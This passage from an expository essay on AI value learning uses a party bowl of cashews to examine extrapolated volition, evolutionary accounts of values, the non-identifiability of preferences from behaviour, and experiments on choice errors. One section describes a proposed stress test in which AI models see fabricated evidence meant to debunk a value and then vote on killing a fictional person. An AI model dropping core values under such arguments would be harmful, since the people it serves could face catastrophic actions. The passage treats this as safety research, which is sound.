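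Arbital adds that if a method of extrapolation found no agreement even about the paperclips, we should suspect the method. This is a sensible test, but it relies on our already knowing some of the right answers and using them to choose the method. Two methods could pass the paperclip test and still disagree about whether to correct a taste for visible food. Nobody has extrapolated a whole person, let alone humanity, so we don't know how much agreement there would be. Experiments in which people reconsider their inconsistent choices test only a small first step of that extrapolation.

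### Defining values by how they evolved

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post from late 2025, argues that coherent extrapolated volition is too vague to specify what a machine should look for. It proposes defining human values as the evolved adaptations that make people prefer some outcomes to others. These include liking flowers, honesty and temperatures around 75°F, and wanting all the money in the local bank vaults. They also include the evolved compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that most of that money belongs to someone else.

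The post admits that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible stories, and it does not claim that biologists have already identified these adaptations. It predicts that AI systems will do most of the remaining research. The definition is meant to give that research a target without requiring researchers to settle the oldest disputes in moral philosophy first.

According to the post, evolved moral intuitions provide only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. Four possible futures, such as human extinction and three kinds of society, can be ranked in 24 ways without ties. If our only intuition is that extinction is the worst, 6 of the 24 rankings fit. If we also rank one of the societies above another out of a sense of fairness, 3 fit. A machine could use any utility function that agrees with one of the remaining rankings, and different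 societies could settle the rest in their own ways.

Partial orderings are more permissive than utility functions, but they cannot contain cycles. No partial ordering can include all three preferences of the forager that gained the most energy by taking B over A, C over B and A over C. If evolution gave people any cyclic motives, someone would have to leave the options unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel do with conflicting choices, or describe the options in finer detail. The evolutionary definition gives no reason to drop one of the preferences, because all three evolved.

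The definition includes a theory of error. People are adapted to life as Stone Age hunter-gatherers, so their responses to conditions those ancestors never met may need correcting. The post's example is the love of sugar and fat, which now leads to diabetes and heart disease.

This test finds mismatches with ancestral conditions, not inconsistencies. The discomfort of leaving food uneaten would pass the test in a famine, even though it makes people's choices depend on what is in view. Many things that people would never give up would fail, such as sex with contraception, which is as far from ancestral conditions as a bowl of salted cashews at a party.

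Even when the test finds a plausible error, we have to decide what to do about it. In the post, AI systems ask whether they should respect people's love of sugar as it is, or the tastes people would have if they were perfectly evolved for modern life. Other options include a compromise between the two or a better version of the weight-loss drug Ozempic. Perfect adaptation is an odd ideal, though, because in a world with sperm banks, selection might favour men who longed to donate every week. Few men would see that longing as a corrected version of their values.

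The post concedes that evolutionary psychology "doesn't really answer this question". For serious mismatches with no easy fix, it goes back to asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and adds the condition that they were also "more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point. The hardest cases therefore still require the extrapolation that the evolutionary definition was meant to replace.

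A reader of the post objected that evolved values are more likely to support tribalism than concern for all of humanity. The post extends fairness to everyone on Earth because people now belong to one global trading society, but it excludes AI systems and calls sympathy for them a maladaptive category error. It treats them differently because evolved beings have their own interests and can benefit from cooperating, whereas people can build a machine to want what its builders want. Whether or not that is a good reason, it concerns what would happen now. Our ancestors never dealt with foreigners on other continents or with intelligent machines, so their history alone cannot explain why we should be fair to those foreigners but not to machines.

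### When a useful past counts against a value

Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. If people hold their values because those values helped their ancestors reproduce, they may have no reason to think the values are correct. Street (2006) gives the best-known argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against realism, the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection.

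Street argues that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Most people think they should stay alive, look after their children and return favours. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might sometimes feel that a situation called for killing another man's children. Selection probably acted on simple inherited tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than on complete moral judgments, which people learn.

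A realist has to explain how this influence relates to the independent truth about value. If there is no relation, relying on evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck.

The realist may answer that people can correct distorted values by reflecting. Street replies that reflection always judges some values by others. If evolution distorted all of them, people are using distorted values to judge other distorted values. A realist could make the same objection to coherent extrapolated volition, since thinking faster with the same distorted values would not bring anyone closer to an independent truth.

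A realist could instead claim that evolution favoured true values, because ancestors who could recognise what was truly good had more descendants. Street considers this a poor scientific explanation. The feeling that one should return a favour works much like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. It connects a situation with a response that helped our ancestors, which explains why the feeling spread whether or not one really should return favours. The realist's explanation adds a set of truths about what is good without making the spread of the feeling any easier to understand.

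Street's argument depends on its evolutionary premises, which she calls speculations. It also doesn't undermine people's values if realism is false. She concludes that truths about value depend on what people care about. On that view, natural selection is part of why people care about what they do, and discovering this doesn't show that they tried to track an independent truth and failed.

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) explain the general form of such arguments with a thought experiment. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then find out that someone gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The trees may still be native to Australia, but you no longer have a reason to think so. An evolutionary debunking argument compares natural selection to the pill.

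Some debunking arguments target all values and others only a few, such as egoism, the desire for retribution, or the habit of giving humans priority over other animals. An argument against all values would leave nobody able to say what a machine should do. Even the instruction to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, relies on a value judgment. Anyone who makes a narrower argument avoids this problem but has to explain why it doesn't also apply to the values they keep. Someone might dismiss retribution because it evolved to deter attackers, but biologists also have evolutionary explanations for kindness to relatives and friends.

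Past usefulness therefore supports a feature in some cases and discredits it in others. A pregnant woman's distaste for foods containing toxins deserves some trust, because she still wants a healthy baby. If a craving comes with the thought that food will soon run out, the history of famine explains why someone might think so even when the shops are full, so they should check whether it is true. But where people want something for its own sake and make no claim about the world, the history of the desire seems neither to support nor to discredit it. For example, learning that selection favoured love of children gives parents no reason to love their own children more or less.

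### Teaching machines about debunking arguments

Even unsound debunking arguments could affect AI systems. Dale and Saad point out that a capable system will probably come across them and may change its values in response. A system designed to follow people's informed preferences would also have to predict how people would react to learning where those preferences came from.

Views like Street's do not remove this difficulty. Dale and Saad describe a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose what is wrong for this person depends on what they would conclude after reflecting with full information, and learning certain evolutionary facts would lead them to drop the belief. Evidence for those facts is then evidence that the belief is false. Facts about evolution can count against a value even if there is no independent moral truth, but only because this person would give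 them weight when reflecting.

If developers hide debunking arguments from a system during training, it may find them on the internet later and change in ways that nobody has tested. If they train it to accept some of the arguments, it may apply them too widely. For example, a system that learns to reject prejudice against animals as a product of tribal instincts might also reject special concern for friends and family. Dale and Saad prefer systems that change their values too little over systems that change them too much. People can later correct a system that keeps a mistaken value, but a powerful system that wrongly abandons a value could cause a catastrophe.

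They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which would act only when most or all of its members agreed. As a test, they propose fine-tuning three copies of GPT-4, perhaps as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results) and a defender of common-sense morality. The three models would see fabricated evidence that evolution explains the belief that premature death is bad in a way that undermines it. The models would then vote on whether to kill a fictional person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

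If each member had a 10% chance of falling for the argument, and their errors were independent, all three would fall for it only 0.1% of the time. But copies of one model may share its weaknesses, and if they always failed together, the figure would be 10%. Dale and Saad also note that doing nothing can be unsafe, for example on a highway. The parliament makes sudden changes less likely, but voting will not correct an error that all its members share from the start.

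### Two verdicts on the cashews

Extrapolation seems to favour taking the bowl away, because some guests will later wish they had eaten less if it stays and will be thankful if it goes. Yudkowsky uses a similar prediction to explain why Fred should get box B. The distance is also short, because most guests would accept the decision after a sentence about dinner. But they might reflect further and conclude that a relaxed evening with friends is worth a spoiled appetite. A system that extrapolated all of humanity would probably treat nuts like pizza toppings and let the people at the party decide. A household machine could tell the guests why visible food is hard to resist and then ask them what to do.

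Under the evolutionary definition, the craving may count as an error, since nobody at the party faces a famine. According to the post, societies let people do what they want when the stakes are low, and turn to warnings and social pressure as the stakes rise. A machine following this pattern would leave the bowl on the table for most guests and privately warn one who has diabetes. It could also tell everyone that the craving evolved when food was scarce. But the pleasure of a meal with friends presumably has an evolutionary history too, so the craving's origin is no reason to save one's appetite for dinner.

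## Can behaviour show which choices are mistakes?

A host who wants to correct guests' mistakes has to know which of their choices are mistakes, and the obvious evidence is their behaviour. One evening with a bowl of cashews may be too little evidence, so the AI researcher Paul Christiano asks what a machine could work out with an unlimited amount.

In Christiano's "easy goal inference problem", a machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. For a dinner guest, the table would list how many nuts they would eat at every distance from the bowl, after every lunch and in every company, and everything they would say about it afterwards. The problem is easy only in that nobody has to collect data or save computing time, and Christiano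 considers it wide open.

### Doing better than the person

A machine could imitate a doctor by looking up each choice in the table, but it would also copy every wrong diagnosis. To do better than the doctor, it has to change some entries and keep the rest, and it needs a model of the doctor's mistakes to decide which to change. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Engineers usually train a model by rewarding accurate predictions, but that doesn't help here because the table already predicts everything the doctor will do.

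*Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes two reasons for treating a person as having wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett does so to predict what the person will do. Others do so to learn the person's preferences, in the hope of satisfying them. A model of the person that is good for one purpose can be bad for the other.

Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a small error elsewhere in it could bring its accuracy below 99%, and the machine would then select the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans are not sure that the correct model would eventually do better by predicting finer details. Linguists think sentences have a tree-like structure, yet models that ignored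 this structure predicted the next word better than models that used it.

Preferences are easier to infer from behaviour in narrow tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Most people choose a route fairly sensibly, so a crude model of their errors is good enough. Christiano doubts that such a model would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

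### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the complete table puts no limit on what the person wants. They describe a person with three objects:

- The reward function *R* gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1.
- The policy π is the table of what the person does.
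- The planner *p* turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's rationality and biases.

The machine knows π and looks for a planner and a reward function that fit it, which means that *p*(*R*) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function *R*, let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Then *p*(*R*) = π, so *R* fits the behaviour.

A small example shows that the problem does not depend only on this planner, which may seem contrived. Suppose a guest can eat or abstain, and wants to do one or the other. A planner specifies what the guest does for each of these two desires, so there are four possible planners.

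| Planner | Guest who wants nuts | Guest who wants to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Eats | Abstains |
| Weak-willed | Eats | Eats |
| Contrary | Abstains | Eats |
| Always abstains | Abstains | Abstains |

When the guest eats the nuts, four of the eight combinations of planner and want fit that behaviour. The guest wants nuts in two of those four and wants to abstain in the other two, so a machine that began by treating all eight as equally likely has learned nothing about what the guest wants. The same happens with more possible behaviours and reward functions, because every reward function fits the observed behaviour under the same number of planners.

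We can extend three of these accounts to cover the thanks that Thaler's guests gave him.

| Account of the guest | Why he eats | Why he thanks the host | What a machine should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, and likes cashews | He enjoys them | He enjoys being polite | Refill the bowl |
| Weak-willed, and wants to abstain | He can't resist food he can see | He is relieved | Move the bowl to the pantry |
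| Contrary, and wants to abstain | He does whatever he likes least | He hates thanking people | Remove the nuts, and serve the dishes he always refuses |

No further observation of this guest can separate the accounts, because we can extend each of them to fit whatever he does next.

This ambiguity is worse than the one that researchers on inverse reinforcement learning usually discuss. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers the case where the planner is known. If we also know how the person's actions affect the world and how much the person discounts the future, behaviour determines the reward function except for a term that depends only on the person's situation. For example, if we ignore discounting, we could add 5 points for sitting down at the table and subtract 5 for getting up. Everyone who sits down gets up eventually, so the change would not affect what anyone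 should do. Adding a constant to all the rewards would not affect it either. When the planner is unknown, we can't be sure whether the guest wants the nuts at all.

### How badly a machine could do

The regret of a course of action is the best achievable total reward minus the total it brings. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. According to the theorem, whatever a machine does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

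To see why, let *M* be the largest possible regret, and let *R* be a reward function for which it occurs. Under *R*, the best course of action scores *M* more than the worst. Suppose the machine's course scores *x* less than the best, and so *M* − *x* more than the worst. Reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst course the best, and the machine then falls short of it by *M* − *x*. Since *x* and *M* − *x* add to *M*, one of them must be at least *M*/2.

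Suppose a party lasts four hours, and each hour with the bowl on the table is worth 1 to a guest who wants nuts and −1 to a guest who wants to abstain. An hour without the bowl is worth 0 to both. The largest possible regret is 4. If the machine leaves the bowl out for one hour, the regret is 3 if the guest wants nuts and 1 if he doesn't. Leaving it out for two hours makes the regret 2 in both cases, and no other schedule has a lower maximum regret.

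The theorem concerns the worst case and does not imply that a machine would usually do badly. The reward function that produces the worst case may be one that nobody would find plausible, but a machine that has only the person's behaviour to go on has no grounds for judging it unlikely. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

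### Why the simplest account does not help

Scientists face a similar difficulty when several theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This rule might seem to exclude contrary eaters, since they sound like a needless complication.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three absurd accounts that are nearly as short as any account can be:

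- The person wants nothing, and follows the policy by rote.
- The person is perfectly rational, and wants only to do whatever the policy prescribes.
- The person always picks the worst option, and wants to do anything except what the policy prescribes.

An example with invented numbers shows why these accounts are short. Suppose the shortest program for the guest's whole policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit the guest will produce that policy once we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, which might take 100 bits. No such pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because otherwise we would have a shorter program for the policy. Each absurd account consists of the policy and a brief instruction, so it might take 1,000,100 bits, which is at most 200 bits more than the shortest possible account.

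A machine that accepted any of these accounts would be useless or dangerous. If the guest wants nothing, the machine has no reason to do anything for him. If he wants only to do what he does, he has never made a mistake, and on the third account everything he has done was a mistake.

Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible account from its mirror image. Any planner and reward function that fit the guest's behaviour have a mirror image in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses the signs again before using them. The mirror image predicts the same behaviour but implies that the guest wants the opposite. A standard version of the simplicity rule halves the probability of an account for every extra bit, so a mirror image ten bits longer would be about a thousand times less likely, but the sensible account need not be the shorter one. A programmer can write "choose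 the highest number" as briefly as "choose the lowest", and a list of rewards is about as long as the same list with its signs reversed. In some programming languages, the contrary eater may be slightly shorter to describe.

Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the single symbol 0, but only if they already knew that account.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is much longer than the absurd ones, though they call this a conjecture. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to classify this effect as a bias and specify its strength for each product, but the table of behaviour does not show which effects are biases. People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians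 explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some subjects changed their minds about Allais's gambles after hearing an argument.

This part of the case is weaker, because a short program can contain more information than its output. We can use the laws of motion and the planets' starting positions to predict what would happen if someone moved Mars. A record of the planets' past positions is far longer but wouldn't let us do that. If the brain works by applying a planner to a reward function, describing both might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour, though the mirror image would be about as short.

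The problem matters more for values than for physics because a machine acts only on what it classes as wants. A physicist who draws the line between laws and starting positions in an odd place still predicts the same orbits. An odd line between wants and errors also leaves the machine's predictions of behaviour unchanged, but it changes what the machine tries to achieve.

### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a value or a mistake, and that it cannot get this premise by observing behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions will let the machine infer the rest from data. In Shah and colleagues' maze experiment, just assuming that people are roughly good at getting what they want made a large difference.

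We can drop the contrary planner by assuming that people don't reliably do the opposite of what they want, which is hardly controversial. The guest ate, so we can also drop the planner that always abstains. This leaves the rational eater and the weak-willed one, the two that people argue about.

Suppose two hosts start with even odds on whether a guest wants nuts. The first thinks 10% of people are weak-willed about food and the rest are rational, while the second thinks 80% are weak-willed. A guest who wants nuts will certainly eat them, and one who doesn't will eat them only if he is weak-willed. Both hosts see the guest eat the nuts. By Bayes' rule, the first host puts the chance that he wants them at 1/1.1, or 91%, and the second at 1/1.8, or 56%.

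The host then takes the bowl away and the guest thanks them. If both hosts think such thanks are four times as likely from someone who wanted to abstain, the first host's estimate that the guest wants nuts falls to 71% and the second's to 24%. One therefore concludes that the guest wants nuts and the other that he does not. Watching more guests would not tell them which starting estimate was right, because weak-willed guests who want to abstain empty the bowl as fast as guests who love cashews. The assumption about what thanks indicate is also normative.

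People often agree when they judge one another in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. If so, a machine could use those assumptions, but only where people agree. The weak-willed eater is a harder case than the contrary one because people agree less about it.

A newer method makes the assumption explicit. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study how to learn one reward function from several people who all pursue it imperfectly. Someone must first set an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. The machine then keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits.

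For instance, suppose the rewards for nuts, olives and bread add up to 1. One guest always takes nuts, another always takes olives, and we assume that each guest falls short of the best choice by at most 0.1. The rewards then cannot be 0.2 for nuts, 0.2 for olives and 0.6 for bread, because both guests would fall short by 0.4. If we had assumed a limit of 0.5, those rewards would still be possible.

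Kim and colleagues prove that adding people never enlarges the set of possible rewards, provided the declared limits are true. If people's choices cover enough alternatives, the set can shrink to the rewards that make the ideal behaviour best, even when nobody in the data behaves almost ideally. But if temptation makes the guests lose 0.4 in reward and we declare a limit of 0.1, the machine will rule out the true rewards. Rewards of one third for each snack, which would mean the guests don't care what they eat, also remain possible under any limit. Kim and colleagues need extra conditions to deal with such cases.

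Values may also give evidence about one another. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes Miriam, who wants to avoid the flu and believes a vaccine would help. We can infer that she values being vaccinated without seeing her at a clinic. Such inferences could greatly reduce the number of observations a machine needs, but the method assumes that people's values for means follow from their values for ends. The cashew guest wants an appetite for dinner, knows nuts will spoil it, and eats them. The method would lead us to expect him to value leaving the nuts alone, which the weak-willed account already assumed.

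### Asking people

The theorem still applies if a host asks the guests whether they want the bowl taken away, although asking them is a good idea. The table in Christiano's problem already includes the person's answer to any question, so every account of the guest has to explain his answers too. A contrary eater would give false answers. We dismiss that possibility because we assume that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want.

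The assumption that people answer sincerely is much easier to accept than a figure for how many people are weak-willed, but it is incomplete. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of the questions can change what people report about their own values. If a person would sincerely give different answers under different orders, the assumption does not determine which answer counts.

Another approach is to change how people answer. Developers who train AI systems on human judgments have to assume some rule for how people's answers depend on what they want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports studies with human subjects that tested whether researchers can influence people to express their preferences in a way that fits the assumed rule. If this works, the machine's model of how people answer becomes more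 accurate, so it can interpret their answers correctly. This wouldn't show that the rule is a good one. Guests who learned to compare snacks by how much appetite each leaves for dinner would answer consistently, even if some of them cared more about enjoying the party.

### Looking inside the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns only behaviour, but two people can behave identically while different things happen in their heads. A brain scan might show that one guest thinks about dinner each time he reaches for a nut, while another never does. This would be good evidence that the first guest has not forgotten about dinner.

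Someone who traced every connection in a person's brain would still have to decide which processes to label "preference" and which to label "impulse". Steinhardt and Evans describe a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him in the cockpit. Neuroscientists could study what happens in his brain before the blow, but that would not settle whether the reflex is evidence of his values. A machine would need an answer to that question before it could learn his values from a video of the fight.

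Dopamine neurons in monkeys fired in line with the animals' utility curves, but researchers could connect the firing to utility only by assuming that the monkeys' choices showed what they wanted.

We could add requirements for what counts as a preference. For instance, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs and should affect plans in many different situations. Each requirement excludes some ways of labelling the brain, and a handful might leave only one plausible candidate. Whether they would is partly an empirical question. But people would choose these requirements to match what they already mean by a preference, so the requirements are normative assumptions too.

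Christiano doubts that behaviour can show which choices are mistakes. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, Christiano's best guess is something like reproductive success, which is not the answer people wanted. Progress in cognitive science might also show that the question has no definite answer.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Even if researchers agree on their normative assumptions, their model of how people plan will contain errors. The model's usefulness depends on how much those errors affect the inferred rewards.

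A machine's assumptions about how people plan can greatly affect what it infers from their behaviour. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, a person has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last one. One machine assumes that people plan well apart from random noise. After six days, it assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finally does the work, it attributes the whole sequence mostly to noise and returns to roughly the estimate it had before the first day. A second machine, which allows for the possibility that the person gives extra weight to the present, never concludes that the person doesn't care about the task.

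Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, look for general limits on this kind of damage. They first prove a discouraging result for actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. However close we require the machine's model of a person to be to the truth, there is a possible person for whom the model is that close but whose reward the machine still gets badly wrong.

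Their construction gives the person an unusual habit at exactly the point the machine observes. For example, a guest might want hardly any nuts but be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to stop when 90% of the bowl is gone, to within one part in a trillion. The habit affects only about one dinner in a thousand, so the model is nearly right about him. But if the machine observes one of those dinners, it infers that he loves nuts, when the correct model would have led it to infer that he wants almost none.

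Nobody is likely to have such a habit, and Hong and colleagues prove a more reassuring result for people who behave more smoothly. The condition is strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less likely must not become more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even better should not send them back to vanilla. When this holds for both the person and the model, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most

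(2/*c*) × (average divergence between the model and the person)

where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. The divergence measures how much the predicted probabilities of the person's actions differ from the true ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. If *c* is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

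For some biases, Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence itself. Suppose a person multiplies the value of anything one step later by γ\*, while the model assumes γ. The limit is then proportional to

|γ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ\*))

With γ = 0.9 and γ\* = 0.8, this is 5. With γ = 0.99 and γ\* = 0.98, it is 50, even though the model's error (the gap between γ and γ\*) is ten times smaller. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for people who plan far ahead.

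The researchers simulated walkers who underestimated the chance of slipping or gave too little weight to the future. Small errors in the model of the walkers led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also asked 10 people to play a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, the machine's estimate of where the players wanted to land improved steadily.

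These results support the hope behind the first view, that better psychology will produce better estimates of what people want, but they hold only under conditions that exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model of the person would identify a single reward function, and in the game they knew where the players wanted to land because the rules required them to land on the pad. They also found a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails, and they warn that relying on the guarantee in such a case could lead to very bad inferences that nobody notices.

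*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which errors several common models of human behaviour can tolerate. It concludes that removing all ambiguity and all modelling error is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Finding a bias by intervening

A machine may be able to learn more if it changes a person's circumstances and sees how they react. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for some biases and not for others. In the paper's model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail and learns from the results, while the machine sees only the choices.

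Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal 80% of the time and another 40% of the time. A biased diner remembers 90% of good meals as good, but also remembers 30% of bad meals as good. The first restaurant then seems good 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time, and the second 54%. An unbiased diner in a town where the true figures are 78% and 54% would behave the same way. A machine that saw only the diners' choices could do no better than guess which of them is biased, whatever method it used and however long it watched.

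Confirmation bias works differently, because the distortion depends on what the person already believes. The surer a diner is that a restaurant is good, the more likely they are to remember a bad meal there as a good one. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a person can keep choosing a worse option forever. They also describe a test in which the machine makes the chosen option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, but a biased user who was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it. If the run of failures is long enough, the machine can identify the biased user from the next choice as reliably as we like. In the main version of the test, the user has to stay with the option during the failures, though another version doesn't require this.

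The test can fail when the bias does not depend on beliefs. A diner who forgets some good meals but never mistakes a bad meal for a good one learns from a run of bad meals in the same way as an unbiased diner. As of October 2026, nobody had established whether a machine could detect confirmation bias from behaviour alone.

If we assume that everyone in the model wants good meals, these interventions reveal what a person has failed to notice. Without that assumption, a diner who keeps returning to a failing restaurant might be loyal to the owner. A host could run a similar test by filling the bowl with stale cashews. If a guest kept eating them, taste would not be his reason, but he might just like having something to do with his hands.

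## Do people disown their inconsistent choices when they see them?

When behaviour doesn't show which of a person's choices are mistakes, researchers can show the person two choices that conflict and ask what to do about them. This relies on the mild normative assumption that a choice people correct after noticing the conflict was probably an error, while one they knowingly keep probably reflects something they value. The statistician Leonard Savage applied this test to himself after his choices between Allais's gambles violated the independence axiom. He reversed his preference and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". Economists have since run the test on other people, nearly always with lotteries.

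### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) define a mistake as a violation of an axiom that the person would not have made if they had known it was a violation. They looked for such mistakes among 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

Subjects first saw a series of rules. Coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The picture for transitivity, for example, showed that if a subject chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for them. Subjects could accept the rule and let it make that last choice, or decline it and choose for themselves.

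Three of the six axioms were transitivity, independence and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The other three were dominance, branch independence and consistency. Dominance means choosing the lottery that offers at least as good a chance of reaching each prize level and a better chance of reaching some. Branch independence means that if two lotteries share a part, replacing it with a different shared part should not change the choice. Consistency means giving the same answer when the same question comes up again.

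Some people might accept any rule that an experimenter shows them. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck added six control axioms, each of which reverses the conclusion of a real one. Under the control for transitivity, someone who chose A over B and B over C would get C rather than A. Subjects accepted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the controls 11%. According to their online appendix, 60% of subjects accepted all six real axioms.

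Next, the subjects chose between lotteries that had led people to break the axioms in earlier studies. Those who had accepted an axiom as a rule they wanted to follow broke it 30% of the time, and those who had declined it broke it 24% of the time, which is not a significant difference.

Finally, the subjects saw each rule they had accepted next to the lottery choices that broke it. They could drop the rule, change their lottery choices, do both or leave everything as it was.

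| Rule | Subjects who accepted it | Violations | Left in conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed lotteries to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% | 2% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 1% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% | 5% |
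| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% | 8% |
| All six axioms | about 85% | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| All six controls | 11% | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |

When subjects resolved a conflict between their lottery choices and a real axiom, they changed the choices 79% of the time and dropped the axiom otherwise. When the conflict was with a control axiom, they changed the choices only 36% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms can be mistakes by people's own standards, but do not claim that violations generally are.

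The overall figure of 47% depends on how many questions tested each axiom. Dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 violations, and subjects rarely corrected those. If every axiom counted equally, the figure would be about 57%.

Dominance was the most popular axiom, but also the one that subjects were least willing to apply. In one question, each lottery is like a bag of 100 tickets. Bag A has 10 tickets worth $1.25, 5 worth $9 and 85 worth $9.75. Bag B has 5 worth $1.25, 5 worth $1.50 and 90 worth $9.75. Raising five of A's $1.25 tickets to $1.50 and its five $9 tickets to $9.75 turns it into B, so B is better for anyone who likes money. Yet 59 subjects who had accepted the dominance rule chose A. When they saw the conflict, 27 kept both the rule and their choice, 11 dropped the rule and only 20 switched to B.

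The 27 probably did not see why the worse bag was worse, even with the rule and an explanation on the screen, since it is hard to believe that they valued it. People can see an inconsistency without understanding it, so leaving it alone is weak evidence that they value it. They may also leave it alone because they are tired. Subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given axiom and 40% the last time, though this difference could be chance. In another version of the experiment, in which subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%.

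A correction also may not mean that the original choices were a mistake. One question offered a choice between a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $10, sometimes with a 20% chance of $7 added as a decoy. Among subjects who had accepted the rule, 18 let the decoy affect their choice between the other two lotteries, and 15 of them changed their answers when they saw this. On the first view, they had corrected an error. But if Howes and colleagues are right that a decoy gives useful information to someone with noisy judgement, the original answers may have been sensible too. Once subjects have seen all three lotteries, they can use that information in both questions, so even a careful chooser whose first answers were sensible would end up consistent.

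### The axioms that people correct towards

Other economists soon cited the experiment, mostly as evidence that violations of the axioms are mistakes. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, checked whether it supports such a broad claim. They reproduced the published figures from the original data, then accounted for each subject having given several answers and compared each axiom with its own control.

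Subjects corrected their choices significantly more often for the real axiom than for its reverse in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The comparison for consistency is uninformative because few people accepted its reverse, which left only seven violations to correct. A larger online study by Nielsen and Rehbeck, with 500 people, found a similar result for independence. Subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 31% of violations, and to fit its reverse in 31% of violations of the reverse.

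Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people that tested only irrelevant alternatives. People who accepted the axiom and then broke it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the control. This difference is statistically significant but much smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the figures were 71% and 17%. In the new experiment, 51% of people accepted the reversed rule, compared with only 12% in the laboratory, so many of the online participants probably did not read the rules closely.

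Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity explains why the axioms differ. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involve mixtures of lotteries, and people may not notice that they have broken such a rule. But they also write that violations of independence are better understood as a rejection of the axiom. A machine would need to know which explanation is true, because it should leave a person's choice alone if they have rejected the axiom, but explain the axiom again if they have not understood it. Revision rates alone do not distinguish these cases. Researchers could show subjects how to turn bag A into bag B ticket by ticket, and then count how many still want A.

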